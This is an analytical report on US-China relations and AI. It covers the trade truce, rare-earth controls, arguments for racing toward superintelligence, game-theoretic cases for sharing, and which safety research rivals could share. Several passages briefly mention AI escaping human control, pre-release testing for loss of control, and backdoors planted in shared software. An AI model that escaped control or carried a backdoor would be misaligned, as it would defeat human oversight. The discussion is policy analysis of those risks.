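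China wants to be able to make whatever a rival might refuse to sell it, while still trading and keeping other countries reliant on Chinese goods. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China to deter other countries from cutting it off.

This has worked best with rare earths, since China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Under the rules of April 2025, a company must apply for a licence to export any of seven rare earths and name the final user. Officials can tighten the supply without announcing anything by delaying or refusing licences. In October 2025 China added five more metals and extended the rules to some foreign products that contain tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The Busan truce suspended the October rules but left the April licences in place.

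Both policies predate Xi's rule. Under Hu Jintao, a 2006 science plan aimed to cut China's reliance on foreign technology to 30% by 2020, and rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan spent years developing other sources but still bought more than half of its rare earths from China a decade later.

American chip controls have given any Chinese leader a reason to keep reducing the country's reliance on American chips. When Trump let Nvidia resume selling a less powerful chip to China in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese chipmakers would now lose customers if American chips returned, so they have the same interest in protection as American firms that benefit from tariffs. Even if Washington lifted its controls, much of the old trade might not come back.

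The timing and tone of China's policies depend on Xi. He removed the presidency's term limits in 2018, is now 73 and has no obvious successor. With so few checks on his power, he can also reverse course quickly. In December 2022 China abandoned most of its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks, after Xi had defended them for nearly three years. He could end the thaw just as fast, or give up more to save it than his officials would dare to suggest.

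### What the 2026 summits show

Trump was in Beijing discussing aircraft sales 13 months after the American tariff on Chinese goods reached 145%. By November the two governments had agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Relations can improve within months without a change of leader on either side. People who think the rivalry is structural have to allow for swings of this size.

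But much of the improvement depends on decisions a president can reverse alone. Trump has held back about $14 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, which has annoyed both parties in Congress, and a successor could release them at once. Trump's officials proposed the 20% tariff six days after the Shenzhen meeting.

The mutual deterrence that Baldwin describes explains the present truce better than the friendship between Trump and Xi, because both men were also in charge when each round of the tariff war began. Their governments signed a trade deal in January 2020, but relations collapsed within months as the pandemic spread. Deterrence would continue under their successors for as long as each side needed the other's chips or metals. China's five-year plan and American spending on new mines are both meant to end that need.

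Officials below the leaders have also kept working on trade. 高 (2026) reports in *美方发布“产能过剩”301调查拟议措施* that China's commerce ministry condemned the proposed US tariffs but noted that they exempt the goods on which the two sides plan to cut duties. The ministry asked Washington to speed up those cuts and said a longer truce would suit both countries.

### Signs to watch

The truce expires on 10 January, a day after American tariff exemptions for 178 categories of Chinese goods, according to IANS's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026). Another short extension would be weak evidence that the rivalry is fading, because both governments would also want one if they were only buying time. Suppose the chance of an extension is 90% if the rivalry is fading and 75% if it is lasting. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability that it is fading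 from 50% to only 55% after an extension, but cut it to 29% if the truce lapsed.

Steps that are costly to reverse are more informative.

| What to watch | Points to a passing turn | Points to a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| The truce, January 2027 | A deal that runs for years and cuts tariffs on more than the first $30 billion of goods each way | A lapse, or repeated extensions of a few months |
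| The new Section 301 tariffs, after a hearing on 25 January | Negotiators trade them away for Chinese concessions | They take effect, and firms organise to keep them |
| Chip controls in Congress | Presidents keep the power to relax them | Congress writes them into law with votes from both parties |
| Rare earths | China replaces case-by-case licences with open-ended ones, and foreign buyers stop paying extra for other sources | China restores the October 2025 rules, or buyers go on building refineries during the truce |
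| Chinese purchases of American chips | Companies buy freely when Washington allows it | Officials steer them to Chinese suppliers anyway |

The first $30 billion is an easy start because both governments chose products that neither considers sensitive. The lists include American hair products and Chinese toys, according to AP's *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). Cuts on machinery or electronics would mean more, as both countries are trying to build up those industries at home.

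## The case that each country gains more by getting ahead in AI

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Biden's officials thought a country could lead the race without it ever ending, while Trump's think somebody will win, as Werbach (2025) explains in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Three of Trump's advisers wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country was racing for "global dominance". They expected whoever had the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The White House's autumn 2026 website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, has the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

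The argument for racing is that AI will decide which countries are rich and strong, a small lead can grow into a lasting one, and neither government can rely on the other's promises, so each should get ahead first and negotiate later, if at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an unusually complete version in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since defended much of it. Fortune (2026) points out that Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic's market position, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

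### From better AI to wealth and weapons

David Sacks, who helped write the Action Plan, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), economic growth would lead to military strength because automation cuts the cost of making things, so output grows and the government can spend more on its armed forces. The armed forces also use AI to improve their weapons.

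In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei suggests that powerful AI might allow an economy to grow by 10–20% a year. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 15% a year with such AI while the other grows by 5% without it, the first will be about two and a half times as large after ten years. It could then spend about two and a half times as much on arms as the second without raising taxes.

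Aschenbrenner expects the military effect to come sooner. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence did a century of military research in less than ten years, each year would bring more than ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would then match the coalition's lead over Iraq. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei similarly compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

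These comparisons assume that armies can build and learn to use new weapons about as fast as AI can design them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. That may happen eventually, but a lead of a few months would probably end before then.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even those, by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and producing thousands of interceptors. But an attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly on the first attempt, using methods nobody had tried in war. China has at least 600 warheads, so an attack that disabled 99% of them would leave at least six. Amodei is less sure than Aschenbrenner that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he says a government might not dare to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. If so, a nuclear-armed country could still lose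 a conflict that never seemed to justify a nuclear response.

Another objection is that the country with the most advanced inventions does not always gain the most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain mainly by spreading new machinery more widely through its economy. Even the Action Plan says that slow adoption may be holding AI back more than any shortage of good models. A country a year behind in research could therefore get richer faster if its firms were quicker to use the models they had.

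China may be trying to do this. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. In August 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that American companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories and other workplaces that wasn't available online. The commission thought this might give China an advantage in software for robots, according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). If one country led in robots and the other in language models, it would be hard to say which had won.

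### How a lead could grow

Amodei thinks small leads matter mainly because AI can help build better AI. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that systems smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might use them to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China could get the chips, he feared it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead itself.

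This feedback could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose the capability of the best systems doubles twice a year, and one country is six months behind. The leader's systems are then twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose that, on reaching some threshold, AI speeds up research tenfold, so capability doubles 20 times a year. When the follower reaches the same threshold six months later, the leader's systems have doubled in capability ten more times and are about 1,000 times as capable as the follower's.

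But the follower is still only six months behind. With the same resources, it would go through the same stages at the same pace, so the feedback makes the lead more valuable but not longer. If progress reached a ceiling, the follower would catch up. To make the lead last, the leader would have to use those six months to do something the follower could not undo, such as taking control of the chip supply or disabling the follower's data centres.

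A rival can also steal or copy the work behind a lead. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily steal American methods, or even finished models, and thought someone could explain the key ideas in an hour-long phone call. In their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract capabilities is to train a new model on an existing model's answers. At a House hearing in June, witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier (2026), *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

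People who favour racing see these leaks as a reason to guard the laboratories better. But the leaks also make the decisive lead less likely, since a company that sells its best model to the public cannot easily stop a rival from learning from it. A government could keep the best models secret, but that would slow the economic growth that was supposed to pay for military power.

### Why the other side's promises might not hold

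An agreement to slow down could spare both countries the downsides of racing. Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty "fanciful", because two governments worried enough about superintelligence to sign it would also understand what they could gain by cheating.

He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 100 more, its arsenal grows by 2% and the balance hardly changes. If both have agreed to have none, the same 100 warheads give the one that cheats a monopoly. An agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would be like the second case if a few months of secret work were enough to win.

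Amodei sees no way to enforce a halt and expects authoritarian countries to continue if democracies stop. He also thinks it would be especially bad for the Chinese Communist Party to win. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and police who may refuse orders. AI could replace these forces and read everyone's messages to find dissenters. A dictatorship with these tools might never fall, so even a modest chance that China would cheat on a halt could seem too great a risk.

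However, Amodei's own account of the chip trade gives some reason to doubt that cheating would be easy. In the January 2025 essay, he argues that smugglers could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips may be too many to smuggle. If advanced AI needs millions of chips, a secret project to build it should be hard to hide too. But a government can conceal a data centre on its own territory more easily than a shipment across a border, and better methods may reduce the number of chips the project needs.

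### Getting ahead first and bargaining later

The Action Plan's strategy was to sell American chips, models and software to allies while denying adversaries advanced computing power. It recommended checking the location of exported chips, controlling more of the parts used in chipmaking machines, and penalising allies that supplied what the United States withheld. Congress has received similar advice. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), AI, chips and data security were prominent among the 30 recommendations that the US-China Commission published on 18 November.

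People who want the United States to win disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware. Werbach thinks this helps explain why Trump's officials have accepted more trade with Chinese technology firms, since Washington gains influence over customers who rely on American chips. Amodei compares such sales to arming North Korea and then boasting that an American company made the missile casings. He supports the MATCH Act and another bill, OVERWATCH, which would give Congress a say over chip exports. He also argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever Americans sell it, and Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia suggest he is right.

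Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons. He models this on the bargain under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Amodei would instead build a coalition of democracies that other countries would want to join. He says he wants to stop China from dominating militarily, and that everyone should have the medical and scientific benefits.

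Either offer would face the same problem that supposedly rules out a treaty now. A country strong enough to dictate terms could later break its promise not to interfere, and China could not stop it. Chinese leaders who foresaw this might try to wreck the American programme before it succeeded. Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous" as one side gets further ahead. Copeland describes the same danger, in which a country fights because it expects to be weaker later. A smaller American lead might therefore be safer than a decisive one, even for the United States.

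### Spending a lead on safety

Some people who fear that AI could escape human control also want the United States to stay ahead. They argue that a country with a big enough lead can slow down without losing it. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might have to pause for six months at a critical point to make sure they could control their systems. The United States could do that with a two-year lead and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause. Amodei makes the same case for chip controls, which he thinks would give democracies a "buffer" that they could use to build AI more carefully.

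The obvious objection is that staying ahead may require giving up the caution that a lead is meant to allow, if laboratories respond to Chinese progress by testing less and releasing sooner. Amodei concedes that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries, but he argues that chip controls avoid much of this tension because they slow the rival down without requiring the leader to speed up. This is a good reply as long as the controls work and do not provoke China into a greater effort of its own.

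American companies also compete with one another. If a company's nearest competitor is in the same city, it cannot use a two-year national lead over China to pause, because the competitor would overtake it. Amodei's solution is common rules for companies in democracies. His 2026 policy essay proposes that independent experts test the most powerful models and that the government have the power to block a dangerous release. The Action Plan mostly took the opposite approach. It included research on controlling AI and government tests for security risks, but it called for removing regulation so that private companies could move faster.

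There is little evidence so far that a government would use its lead to improve safety. Amodei himself complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and sensible regulation. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner predicted trends in computing and energy better than he predicted politics, and that export controls have been looser than he expected. A long lead would make caution possible, but the government would still have to choose to be cautious and decide when to pause for safety checks without knowing exactly how far behind its rival was.

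### China's reasons for competing

Chinese leaders can make nearly the same argument about the United States. Werbach quotes Xi urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. In its 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, the Chinese government calls the technology a new focus of international competition and a powerful engine of growth.

Chinese leaders see American controls as containment. In March 2023, five months after the first broad controls on advanced chips, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Chinese leaders can find support for this view in American writing on AI. Amodei wants democracies to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments, and to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade" them from within. He does not speak for the US government, but a Chinese official reading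 him could reasonably conclude that falling behind would threaten the Communist Party's survival. After the White House adopted the term "super intelligence", the commentator Mei Yang (2026) argued in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

China has also learned not to depend on American suppliers. The 2022 rules still allowed Chinese companies to buy the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them, but in October 2023 the United States banned those sales too. A company that had planned its data centres around the H800 had to redo those plans. Beijing sees the American government as the one whose promises don't last, because a new president or a revised rule can cancel them.

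Werbach thinks AI is more a means than an end for China, and that leading Chinese developers think less about human-level AI than their American counterparts do. If the Chinese government shares this view, it will care more about having enough chips and using AI widely than about reaching superintelligence first. China could then be satisfied with being a little behind, which would make the contest less desperate than Aschenbrenner assumes. This could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to agree with Aschenbrenner.

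The 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that talk of a struggle for national survival helps bring one about. It draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who found that governments in the twentieth century often failed to deal with threats to all humanity because they put national defence first. A defender of racing can answer that American rhetoric did not create China's ambition, since China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a July 2017 plan, well before the chip controls or Aschenbrenner's essay. But the rhetoric may have persuaded some Chinese leaders that they were competing for survival as well as for markets, which would make them much less willing to accept second place.

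### When the gap matters more than the gain

The political scientist Joseph Grieco explained in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) why a state might turn down an agreement over relative gains. Like Mearsheimer, he started from the lack of any authority above states, and he reasoned that a state has to ask whether a partner will later use its larger share of the gains against it. He expressed the value of an agreement to a state as

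*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* measures how much it worries about the difference.

Suppose an agreement to share AI research is again worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China. If *k* is 0, the United States values the agreement at 10 and signs. The value falls to 5 if *k* is 1, and to 0 if *k* is 2. If *k* is any higher, the United States refuses and gives up a real gain of 10. China could prevent this by transferring 2.5 of its own gain to the United States, which would leave each country with 12.5. But the benefits of research would be hard to divide so evenly, because nobody knows beforehand what the research will lead to.

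Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this effect weakens quickly when more than two states matter. Suppose the United States cares only about how its gain compares with its rivals' average gain, and a third power gains nothing from the agreement. The rivals' average gain is then 7.5, so signing puts the United States 2.5 ahead. If it refused and the third power took its place on the same terms, the rivals would gain 12.5 on average and the United States would gain nothing.

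Snidal accepted that Grieco's argument was strong when only two states were involved, or when a few were much more powerful than the rest. Frontier AI is close to this case, because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in the same year that relative gains matter only if a state can use its advantage to harm the other, for instance because a war would now do it little enough damage to be worth fighting. Both countries have good reason to worry about the gap if a lead in AI would let one overpower the other, but much less reason if nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

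The gap also depends on what the two countries share. A new way of training models might help one far more than the other, but a warning that stopped a pandemic might be worth about 10 to each, in which case the gap would be zero and *k* would make no difference. Amodei doubts that most international cooperation on AI will work, but he makes an exception for preventing biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

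## The case that cooperation is worth more, in full and limited forms

Amodei makes his exception for biological weapons because they would harm both countries. Others use the same reasoning to argue for much more cooperation. Some of them think AI's gains are so large, and its dangers so widely shared, that the United States and China should agree how to divide the gains instead of competing for them. Others expect the two countries to compete regardless, and want them to cooperate only on a short list of dangers.

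### A sure share or a gamble

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that everybody should share in the benefits of superintelligence, because creating it would put everybody at risk. Fairness may not persuade a government, but there is also an argument from self-interest.

Suppose AI will yield 10 units of benefit. Two countries can agree to take 5 each, or they can compete, which gives each an even chance of ending up with 9 or 1. Both choices bring 5 on average. But a country would spend its first few units on what it needs most, so later units matter less. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, which makes every doubling equally valuable:

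value of the sure share = ln 5 = 1.61

value of the contest = ½ ln 9 + ½ ln 1 = 1.10

Going from 1 unit to 5 adds 1.61 to a country's utility, while going from 5 to 9 adds only 0.59. The contest is worth the same as a guaranteed 3 units, so a country should prefer any guaranteed share above 3.

The division need not be equal. If both countries believe the United States has a 75% chance of winning, it should accept no less than 5.2 of the 10 units and China no less than 1.7, which leaves about 3 to bargain over. Overconfidence can make agreement impossible. If each country thinks its own chance is 80%, each will demand at least 5.8 units, and no division of 10 can satisfy both.

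Sharing looks better still if the contest itself is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, would make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the contest leaves both countries with nothing, and no such danger if they share. A logarithm makes a total loss infinitely bad, so this example uses a government that values every unit equally. It should compete if its chance of winning is above 57%, modestly higher than the 50% threshold without the danger. A government that put its chance of winning at 75% should still compete unless it put the chance of disaster above 29%.

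The usual objection is that states do not value power as people value money. A state with 9 units of military power might be able to take the other's 1, so the last few units could be worth more than the first. If the value of power rises with its square, a sure 5 units is worth 25, while an even chance of 9 or 1 is worth 41 on average, so a state would prefer the gamble.

One reply is that many of AI's benefits are not forms of power. A cancer drug is just as useful to American patients if Chinese patients have it too. Where AI does bring power, Mearsheimer assumes that states want above all to survive. If 3 units are enough to deter an attack, a share of 5 keeps a country safe, while the contest has a one-in-two chance of leaving it exposed. Nuclear weapons have worked roughly like this, since China has relied for decades on far fewer warheads than the United States.

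The reply fails if AI can defeat deterrence, because then only dominance is safe. The example also assumes that each country can count on receiving its 5 units every year. No court could enforce such a promise, and a government that expects its rival to cheat may do better to compete, even if it would prefer to share.

### How far the race is a story

A government that believes its rival is racing for dominance will see little point in offering to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

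*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but people in China mostly do not describe AI as a race. The passage adds that many people in the West who promote the idea of a race stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation, and that the companies racing to build human-level AI are mainly American and are racing each other.

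There is good evidence that companies have found the story of an AI race with China useful. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the largest technology firms have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used the race to argue against copyright rules. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, supporters ran advertisements warning that China would get the upper hand without it, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

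The story comes from officials and commentators as well as companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and traced the Cold War comparison largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter. They might sincerely believe this, since AI has obvious military uses.

A claim can also be true even if the people who make it profit from it. China does want to lead the world in AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only that it is racing for superintelligence in order to dominate. It is harder to explain why China was not in that race. Brookings attributed Chinese developers' different priorities partly to constraints on their industry. If Chinese companies ignored superintelligence because they lacked the chips, they might start racing as soon as they had enough.

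They might also start racing because Americans keep telling them that a race is under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely accepted. It also points out that the US has not raced consistently, since Trump's officials have let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But by autumn 2026 the White House was openly promising to win a race. If talk of a race does cause one, Ó hÉigeartaigh's description will become less accurate than it was when he wrote it.

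Other critics accept that the two countries compete but object to the word "race". Critics in Lawfare say that military AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what the leader knows. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI models are becoming cheap, interchangeable goods. In 2025, the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. This is good evidence that no company can easily keep a lead, but weaker evidence that no country can, because the lead could pass from one American company to another.

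### Whether joint research is better research

Many American and Chinese academics already work together. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) names China as the West's leading partner in AI research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author. American companies have also run laboratories in China. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced the deep residual network, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks.

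People who want more joint US-China research often say that other researchers cite it more. The main evidence comes from *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. The last author of a paper usually runs the laboratory, so the study assigns each paper to that person's country. It then compares each joint paper with papers that have the same year, team size and last-author affiliation.

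Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations in their first two years than the matched papers did. American-led papers with a Chinese co-author had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years. The five leading AI conferences, where reviewers cannot see who wrote a paper, also accepted joint papers at a higher rate.

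However, strong teams may choose each other. AlShebli and colleagues tested part of this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. That controls for the last author's ability but not the co-authors', and the study's data suggest that co-authors from the other country are unusually able. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China collaborated with Americans at a rate of 54%, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not moved. As a group, the movers also had more experience and more citations than other scientists in China. A laboratory head who recruited one of them would probably get a better paper even if they both worked in the same country.

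A Chinese co-author may also attract citations from Chinese readers. AlShebli and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they left out citations from the lead author's own country. But for an American-led paper, this test still includes every citation from China, where a Chinese co-author is likely to be best known.

A better test of collaboration's value is what happens when politics interrupts it. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health investigated hundreds of scientists, mostly over resources they had received from China. The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that joint work in the life sciences then declined, and that American scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than those with partners elsewhere. This suggests that the partnerships were valuable, though the investigations may also have reduced the time and funding these scientists had.

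Selection does not remove the case for joint work. If the best partner for a project lives in the other country, a government that forbids the partnership leaves the team with a less suitable one. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States might lose more from this, because its most-cited partnerships are with China, while China's partnerships with several other countries are cited more than those with the US. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* reports a similar imbalance for all fields of research from 2010 to 2019. Without the joint papers, the output of China's partners falls disproportionately compared with China's own. But this assumes that the authors would have written nothing in their place.

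This evidence supports letting academics work together, but it is a poor guide to whether the two countries should build frontier AI together. The citation data end before ChatGPT's release, and the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. A citation also shows only that someone, possibly in a third country, found a paper useful.

### Competing while cooperating on a few dangers

Limited cooperation has official American backing. On 10 November 2026, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to keep competing over AI but also to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings. They would exchange methods of testing advanced models before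 release and of keeping humans in command. Either country could also use the direct line they agreed on in September to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

None of this would limit what either country builds. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A government can support limited cooperation and still agree fully with Amodei about the importance of staying ahead.

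The position depends on finding dangers that one country can reduce without making the other less safe. Terrorists and criminals are the obvious candidates. MIT Technology Review's *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) argues that they are a greater danger than rival states, because the threat of retaliation, which can deter a state, may not deter an extremist group.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, describes another danger, which comes from the rivalry itself. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), she warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese system accidentally damaged an American network, American officials might retaliate before they knew what had happened. Xiao recommends communication about major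 incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, more talks between experts, and confidence-building measures for military AI. She asks Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a rival but doesn't ask Beijing for a similar change. Yet sharing information about incidents would require both governments to admit failures they might prefer to hide.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he accepts that distrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much cooperation on nuclear weapons for now. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would look for red lines that both sides could accept. He also proposes cooperation in many other areas, including loss of control, biological risks, unemployment, weather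 forecasting and digital education. Forecasting storms together would be safe and useful, but it would do little about the dangers that make cooperation urgent. Sun hopes such projects would improve relations and make harder subjects easier to discuss.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). He proposes that auditors test every model before release for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would set the standards. American websites and cloud companies could offer a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed, and China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Models that passed could then compete on their merits in both countries.

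MacCarthy expects the US and China to ban each other's models if there are no security guarantees, so his plan would benefit each country even if it cared only about itself. He cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models. A ban would leave those businesses with fewer and often more expensive choices.

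A certificate would be less reliable for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain a downloaded copy to remove its safeguards. Each government would also have to trust tests that the other helped design. The chairmen of the two House committees already doubt that ordinary tests can find every danger in a Chinese model, and they would probably want to keep restricting models that passed.

### Which safety subjects rivals can share

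Bessent and Xiao both want the two countries to discuss how they test AI models. But some safety work also makes AI more capable. For example, developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, and the same training makes it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore propose checking four risks before rivals work together on a subject:

1. The work could advance the most capable AI anywhere, including abilities that are dangerous.
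2. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead, either through the results or through what its researchers learn along the way.
3. It could expose other secrets. Two countries could not properly study how AI might attack their computer networks without discussing where those networks are weak.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

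The first two tests check for leaking capability, and a project can pass one and fail the other. For example, a discovery that helps both countries equally leaves the gap between them unchanged but adds to the dangers they face. Bucknall and colleagues applied all four tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main risk | How suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance | More suitable |
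| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the rules to favour its own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build more capable models, or tampers with them | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack | The test reveals secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

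Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. For example, checking a company's claim about how much computing power it used need not reveal how it trained the model. Protocols also reveal little, since they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers look for ways to draw out a model's full abilities. Telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its performance on many tasks, so a tester who shared that trick would also have shared a way to make models more capable. Even a score alone can help a government trying to build a dangerous model, by showing whether its latest attempt is better than the one before.

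These judgments are about whole areas, and projects within an area may differ. A test for false or biased answers could be safer to share than a verification method that requires inspectors to study a secret chip. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out work on evaluations or infrastructure. They also did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a risky project might still be worth doing if it prevented a large enough disaster.

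Grieco's formula for relative gains can be used to weigh the benefit of sharing a safety method against the risk of leaking another technique. Suppose the method is worth 10 to each country, but sharing it also gives China a technique worth another 3. The United States then values the exchange at 10 − 3*k*, where *k* is how much it cares about China gaining more than it does. It should share the method if *k* is below about 3.3. If the leaked technique were worth 20 to China, the United States should share only if *k* were below 0.5.

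The two sides may have little in common even on a subject that is safe to discuss. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. They found strong agreement on making AI reliable and on telling users how it works, moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing, and weak agreement on privacy and legal liability.

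American and Chinese documents sometimes used the same words for different concerns. In the American documents, the concern was whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The comparison is also somewhat dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and drew heavily on an order by President Biden that Trump has since withdrawn.

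Siddiqui and colleagues did not test whether talks would leak capability. They recommend that the two governments discuss testing for abilities that affect national security, which seems to conflict with the findings of Bucknall and colleagues, since evaluations are most sensitive in this area. But they suggest starting with which dangers to test for and how much danger is too much. Officials could agree that no company should release a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, without sharing their test questions. This would be closer to a protocol than to a shared evaluation. For ordinary product safety, where less is at stake, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend detailed work on technical standards.

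The same distinction applies to Bessent's plans. The warning line mainly needs a protocol for what counts as an incident and who must report it. Exchanging test methods could leak much more, depending on whether officials describe their general approach or hand over the tests.

### Talks as a way to gather information or buy time

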